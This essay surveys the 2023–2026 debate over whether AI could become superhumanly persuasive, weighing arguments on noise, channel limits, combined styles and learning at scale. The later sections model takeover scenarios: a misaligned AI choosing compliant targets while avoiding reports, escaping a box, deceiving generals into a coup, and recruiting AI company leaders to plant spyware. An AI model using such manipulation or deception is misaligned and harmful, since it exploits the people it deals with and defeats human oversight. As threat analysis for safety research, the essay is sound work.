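If a persuader had a perfect model of one employee, including her moods, her loyalties and everything her colleagues would say to her, it would know in advance whether any message it considered would work. It could find her reachable set much more easily than one that had to guess, and it would notice openings that nobody else would, such as a grudge she has never mentioned or an hour of the week when she approves things without reading them.

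It could also predict when no message would work, and then try her colleague or wait until her circumstances changed. This makes the weaker claims about persuasion much more plausible, because a persuader that can choose its target and timing only has to find one person it can persuade at some point.

What the target can be made to do depends on her and on the channel, so a better model of her can't add to it. A persuader who knows her secret can pick the right threat, but the same threat would have worked if someone had sent it by chance. Months of contact may get her to do things that no single letter could, but that is because the channel is longer, and a persuader with a poor model could use it too, though less well.

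## The dispute over a ceiling on persuasive skill (2023 to 2026)

Even a persuader with a perfect model of its target can use only the ways of persuading that work on that person. People who write about AI disagree about how many of these exist, and so about whether a machine could become far more persuasive than the best humans or would soon reach a limit.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the best-known forecast in October 2023. In a post that Tadepalli reproduces, he predicted that AI would surpass humans at persuasion long before it surpassed them in general intelligence, which could have "some very strange outcomes". Three years later, Elon Musk posted that a great many people would be "one-shotted" by super-persuasive AIs, and that he might be one of them.

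Altman's forecast is about which of two abilities arrives first, so it could come true even if AI only slightly outdid the best humans. Not everyone accepts that order. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, ranks persuasion among the most important AI capabilities to worry about. But Linch wrote most of the article before the evaluator METR published its November 2026 report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to a note added afterwards, superhuman persuasion now seems somewhat less likely to arrive before fully automated AI research.

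### Ten words on a podcast

In a 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bryan Caplan said that no ten words could make him kill himself, adding, "Words don't work that way." He offered this in passing as an example, just after Wiblin had agreed with him that intelligence makes only so much prediction or manipulation possible. People now quote the remark as an argument against superhuman persuasion in general.

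Wiblin agreed with that too, then raised Holden Karnofsky's argument that machines could overwhelm humanity by their numbers, even if they were no more capable or persuasive than competent people. Anyone with the hardware can copy software, while a child takes 15 to 20 years to become useful. Caplan wasn't worried about this either, as long as humans program the machines to serve human ends.

Earlier in the same interview, Caplan gives examples of effective persuasion. He had polled his Twitter followers on how many children he had talked them into having, and the total came to hundreds. He wouldn't be surprised if more than 1,000 people existed because of his book *Selfish Reasons to Have More Kids*. He also thinks it is very hard for a normal person to follow a very biased news source for a long time without picking up its views.

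Having a child is a much bigger decision than signing a petition, but Wiblin, whose wife was pregnant, said it had been a close call and put the chance that the book had tipped him at 10% or 20%. The book presumably worked best on people like him, who were nearly undecided and willing to read a book on the subject. This doesn't contradict Caplan's remark about ten words and suicide, but it does make the remark a poor guide to what longer messages can do to people who are already wavering.

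### Luck and skill

One argument from the online debate compares persuasion with games. Nobody can be much better at noughts and crosses than a bright child, because the game is so simple, whereas the best chess players beat strong amateurs nearly every time. On this view, great skill makes a large difference mainly in fields with clear rules, measurable results and little luck, and persuasion isn't one of them. Famous politicians rose to power once or twice, in circumstances that suited them, and there are no good examples of anyone doing this in one political system after another. Beyond a fairly low level of ability, salespeople succeed mostly by finding the right customers and making many attempts. Hypnosis doesn't seem to be a counterexample, since unhypnotised people in Orne and Evans's laboratory readily did the same things as hypnotised people.

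Suppose luck decides 90% of conversations, with even odds, and skill decides the rest. A perfect persuader would then succeed in 55% of conversations (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1), and more intelligence wouldn't raise that rate.

A reply follows from the same numbers. That persuader would have about a 99.9% chance of winning more than half of 1,000 independent conversations. Similarly, a single hand of poker is mostly luck, but good players reliably come out ahead over thousands. Noise therefore protects one gatekeeper much better than it protects an electorate. Some of the noise may also come from the persuader's ignorance. A salesman's results would seem less subject to luck if he knew which customers had received bad news that morning. Nobody knows how much of the apparent luck in persuasion comes from such ignorance.

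In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest, especially if the trained people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They base this on the argument from noise, because they think persuasion, like political forecasting, has a high "irreducible error" that no amount of ability can remove, and that humans are already close to the limit.

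The condition about self-interest matters because, as Narayanan and Kapoor complain, experiments usually ask subjects to give up nothing, or to make a small sacrifice that people often make voluntarily, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* doesn't refute the prediction. The AI in that study got people to give away more of a £1 bonus than professional fundraisers did, but the same complaint applies, and the human persuaders typed by themselves, without prepared text, rather than working in teams with tools.

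The study of AI and champion debaters weakens part of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning. They argue that human slowness is irrelevant in most fields, and they expect AI to far outperform people only in the few where human limitations make a real difference. In the study, speed gave the AI most of its lead over the debaters.

*Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) starts from the claim that the easiest way to get someone to do something is to find an action that is good for them and show them true evidence that it is. Binder compares this to a dealer who buys shares from people who want to sell now and later sells them to people who want to buy. Both customers get what they want, and the dealer keeps the difference in price. An AI could likewise search for actions that benefit both the target and itself. To get more computing power, for example, it might show a finance director a contract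 that saves the company money and also gives the AI access to a larger data centre.

Binder treats honest persuasion as a lower bound on how persuasive an AI could be, and expects that bound to be well above human level. His view and Narayanan and Kapoor's could both be right, because an AI might be brilliant at finding deals but no better than an ordinary con artist at getting people to ruin themselves. The omnipotence claim requires both abilities. But an AI seeking power might need only the deals, since the finance director can check the savings much more easily than what the AI intends to do with the computers.

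### What evolution and advertisers have already tried

A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suspected that people are already very good at persuasion because it has long affected how many children they have, while selection for mathematical ability has been much weaker. If that's right, human persuaders are closer to the limit than human mathematicians are, and AI should surpass people at mathematics long before it surpasses them at persuasion, which is roughly the opposite of Altman's order.

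The commenter wasn't sure, because language models can already write good oral arguments for the US Supreme Court. Others answered that structured debate is a different skill from whatever Charles Manson used to build a cult.

Hugo Mercier argues that evolution would also have made people better at resisting persuasion. When both sides of a contest improve together, each can be highly skilled and still fail often, as cheetahs do when they chase gazelles. But we can infer little from this about a new kind of competitor. Evolution has favored fast cheetahs for a very long time, but a car is still faster because it isn't limited to muscle and bone. Human persuaders were similarly limited to the people they could meet and to one brain that gets tired, and listeners evolved to resist persuaders with those limits.

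*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) also raises the possibility that language models might not add much to persuasion, because whole industries, including advertising and political campaigning, have long refined it. One reply to trevor1, who believed that a short message could change millions of minds, likewise argued that millions of people already compete to write the most convincing social media post, so the most influential posts are probably close to the best that anyone could do with a standard message.

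The same person thought "the sky's the limit" if a superintelligence wrote a different message for each reader. Far fewer people have competed at writing such tailored messages, so there may be more left to discover, though experiments with personalisation have found only small gains so far. Someone else replied that it depends on the size of the request. They were sure an AI could sell them a $50 product, but couldn't imagine it getting them to attack someone they love.

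### How much fits through the channel

Some sceptics think the communication channel will limit any persuader, however clever. They point out that two computers can show the same picture and accept the same keystrokes while one runs Windows and the other Linux. An attack that works on one will generally fail on the other, and an attacker can't tell from the picture which is which. An AI that sees only what a person types may have the same trouble working out what is going on in that person's mind.

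Someone who types 40 words a minute for 100 hours produces 240,000 words. At about ten bits of information per word, that is 2.4 million bits. A brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, so the text can determine at most a tiny fraction of them.

The reply is that a persuader doesn't need to know most of the details of a target's brain. People's brains have a lot in common, which an AI can learn from what other people have written, and a yes-or-no decision may depend on a few facts about the target, such as a debt or a grudge. Similarly, a doctor can choose the right medicine without knowing the position of every molecule in the patient. This reply is good for ordinary decisions but much weaker for an exploit that would depend on the exact wiring of one brain.

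The experiment with champion debaters gives some evidence that the speed of the persuader's output also matters. When the researchers slowed the AI to human typing speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. That result is consistent with both having reached the most anyone can achieve at that speed, though it may be a coincidence. At full speed the AI did much better, so if there was a ceiling, faster output raised it.

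Developers also keep giving AI systems more ways to communicate. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* asked why anyone assumes that an AI would use only words when it can already generate images, video and sound.

### Great persuaders in one machine

In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander discusses a 2025 scenario he helped write about the near future of AI. He says the team argued about whether to include "superpersuasion" and eventually weakly predicted that it is possible. He treats charisma as an ordinary skill, which some people learn from fewer social interactions than others need. He argues that even an AI that could only match the best humans could combine Bill Clinton's charm, Otto von Bismarck's statecraft, and Steve Jobs's salesmanship, and could appear on a video call as the most attractive person you have ever seen.

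Alexander doubts that the best human persuaders are anywhere near the limit. He compares Clinton to the sprinter Usain Bolt, who is at the far end of a bell curve. If the laws of physics prevented anyone from running faster than 15 miles an hour, many athletes would reach that speed and none would stand out. Since Bolt does stand out, his speed probably reflects the size of the human population, not a physical limit. On a bell curve, the best of 8 billion people should be around 6.3 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 800 billion around 7.0. It would be a strange coincidence if Clinton had the greatest possible charisma.

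This is a good argument against a ceiling at the human record, but it doesn't show how far above the record the ceiling is. It is also about persuaders' skill rather than their effect on listeners. An archer can keep getting steadier without scoring more than ten with one arrow, and a persuader could likewise keep getting more skilled after winning over everyone who can be won over. Alexander doesn't claim more than this. He worries that people will hear "superpersuasion", think of a godlike power to hypnotise everyone, and dismiss it, when it might only be another step or two beyond Steve Jobs.

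Another argument from the online debate is that any one great persuader may fail with most people, but most people are susceptible to somebody. How much an AI would gain by combining their styles depends on whether they appeal to different people. Suppose there are ten styles and each works on 10% of the population:

| Who responds to each style | Share of people that all ten together could persuade |
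|---|---|
| Different people every time | 100% |
| A random 10% each time | 65% |
| The same people every time | 10% |

The truth is probably somewhere in between. Someone who laughs at a television preacher may adore a technology founder, and Alexander thinks that even people immune to slick charisma have a favourite writer they trust for thinking so clearly. But a lonely person may be easier for all ten to persuade. The AI would also have to work out which style suits its target before the wrong one puts them off.

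Great persuaders also had advantages that a machine cannot gain by copying their speeches. Jobs had products that people wanted, and Bismarck had the Prussian state. The Russian royal family listened to the mystic Rasputin largely because they believed he could heal their son, a reason that the men who murdered him did not share.

### Preferences that go round in circles

Inconsistent preferences could give a persuader more ways to influence someone. Suppose an employee won't break a security rule to please a colleague, but she will stay late to please a colleague and will break the rule to get home on time. Each choice is understandable, but no single ranking of the rule, the colleague and the evening at home fits all three.

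A persuader that can choose which two things the person weighs against each other can get either result. It can present the request as a favour to a colleague if it wants her to keep the rule, or wait until she is about to miss her train if it wants her to break it. This gives it control over her in both directions, as the omnipotence claim requires, without changing anything she values. One contributor to the online debate suggested that the less consistent someone's preferences are, the more an observant AI could exploit them.

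However, some preferences lie outside such a circle. If she puts her child's safety above all three things, the persuader can't get her to give it up by rearranging the choices among them. People can also learn which of their preferences form circles. After breaking the rule once, she might arrange for someone else to handle requests late in the day. And many people have a few commitments they don't weigh against anything, which is roughly what a gatekeeper needs.

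### Learning from a billion conversations

The professional canvassers in the 2026 experiments had typically held around 10,000 conversations. A chatbot with a billion users who each talked to it once a day would hold more than that every second.

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky expect machines to pass human level in every field. In *The Problem* (2025), written with Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, they argue that there is no ceiling at human-level capabilities, and that once people find a way to automate a mental task, computers generally end up doing it far better. Their example is the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never winning a match against the worst professionals to never losing one against the best.

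A Go program can play millions of games against itself, and the winner is clear as soon as each game ends. A persuader has to learn from people, and may have to wait months to find out whether someone has really changed their mind. Researchers still trained models to be more persuasive in a 2025 study of British political opinions, so some participants in the online debate go too far when they conclude that such training is impossible because nobody can measure at scale how persuasive a reply was. But the study measured opinions, which people will report on request, and nobody can collect millions of examples of employees betraying their employers.

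Tadepalli treats persuasion as a test of whether progress on tasks with checkable answers carries over to fuzzier ones. He thinks the lack of effects in elections shows that it mostly hasn't. Linch adds that if AI were as good as professionals at much of the work, industries that depend on persuasion should have adopted it as eagerly as software engineers have, but their use of it looks normal for office jobs. This is evidence about AI in 2026, when many companies were still working out how to use it, so little can be inferred from it about where the ceiling is.

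### Can societies keep up?

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* reports a friend's view that there is "mostly an efficient market for power". On this view, if there were an easy way to take over a country by talking, somebody would have used it, and everyone else would have learned to block it.

The post answers with the examples of Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his chance, but an AI could also wait, and much of Leninism is advice on how to destabilize a stable society. These examples show that a person can sometimes talk and scheme their way to enormous power. But they include only people who succeeded, and the post admits that most people with such ambitions fail.

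Another of the post's examples, religion, partly supports the friend. Adults are hard to convert because they already hold competing beliefs, and the post says that most religions grew mainly through births, conquest or adoption by rulers. The post still predicts that an AI would do better than human cult leaders, because it is far easier to convert people to a god that answers prayers.

People have already started to adapt to chatbots, for instance by ignoring unsolicited messages that look AI-written. But adaptation depends on somebody noticing the trick and having time to warn others. A scam sent to a million people will soon be in the newspapers, whereas other people may never see a message that an AI writes for one employee. A warning is also no use after the employee has done something irreversible.

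Rival persuaders could help to limit each other. A commenter on the same post argued that power over other people is zero-sum, so if AI made everyone more persuasive, more people would compete for power, which might end up more evenly spread. The commenter also thought that a few owners of very expensive machines might instead get nearly all the power.

### Some person or this person

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* and Linch both argue that a persuader could be extremely dangerous without being able to persuade everyone. Linch calls a system superhuman if it is meaningfully better than the best humans in several important ways, such as being a better politician than Clinton or a better diplomat than Zhou Enlai. This doesn't require cognitive exploits or anything like hypnosis. Linch expects this ability to play a key part in many of the earliest and most likely AI takeover scenarios.

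How much persuasion a takeover needs depends on whether the AI can choose its targets. Suppose one person in 10,000 would comply with a dangerous request. A chatbot with a billion users would have about 100,000 such people among its users. The probability that a particular group of five people includes at least one is 1 − 0.9999^5, or about 0.05%.

| What the AI wants | Whom it needs | If 1 in 10,000 would comply | If 1 in 5 would comply |
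|---|---|---|---|
| Someone to rent a server for it | Any of a billion users | 100,000 candidates | 200 million candidates |
| Victory for its candidate in an evenly split election | Voters on the other side | A lead of 0.01 points | A lead of 20 points |
| Release from a box | Any one of five employees | 0.05% chance | 67% chance |
| Approval from a board | At least three of five directors | 1 chance in 100 billion | 5.8% chance |

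These figures assume that people decide independently and that employees and directors are no harder to persuade than anyone else. People with access to something dangerous have usually had training and have more to lose, so the figures in the last two rows are probably too high.

The persuader also has to find its 100,000 people without alarming the others. If it approached users at random and one in 1,000 reported it, there would be about ten reports for every success, and only about a 9% chance of a success before the first report. If it could choose people well enough that one in 100 complied, that chance would rise to about 91%. A good target model may therefore help more with choosing whom to approach than with deciding what to say.

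Willing strangers can sometimes bring the AI closer to the people it needs. If each of the five employees had 200 friends and relatives, with no overlap, the chance that at least one of those 1,000 people would comply would be about 9.5%. That person would still have to influence the employee or steal a key. One commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* imagined a likeable AI, not necessarily a very clever one, that attracts several talented people and gets them to work together for it. People with different skills who all trust the same AI could do things together that none of them could do alone.

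Linch's definition of persuasion also includes changing what people expect others to do, such as making generals believe that all the other generals support a coup. Suppose ten generals would each join only if at least seven of the others did. An AI that privately convinced each of them that the other nine would join could get all ten to do so, without making anyone want the coup more. It would have to persuade ten particular people, but each would only have to believe one fairly ordinary lie. The plan would fail if enough of them checked with each other first.

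*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* names the leaders of AI companies as the first and most obvious targets. With their help, an AI could hide spyware in the code that its models write for customers worldwide. This step again requires persuading particular people, so the 100,000 willing strangers are of little use. The post argues that these leaders are easier to persuade than most people, because they tend to expect AI to turn out well and are biased towards what they have made. That may be true, but they also have boards, security staff and rivals who would like to catch their mistakes.

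*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* gives a better reason to worry about particular people. It argues that people will usually benefit from trusting the AI, which makes a salesman the wrong comparison, and that the main question is whether they will notice when something is off. For a leader who has taken an AI's advice every day for a year, the chance of complying could be far higher than one in 10,000, though it would still depend on the request. The leader might approve an AI-drafted budget without reading it closely but refuse to give the AI control of the army.
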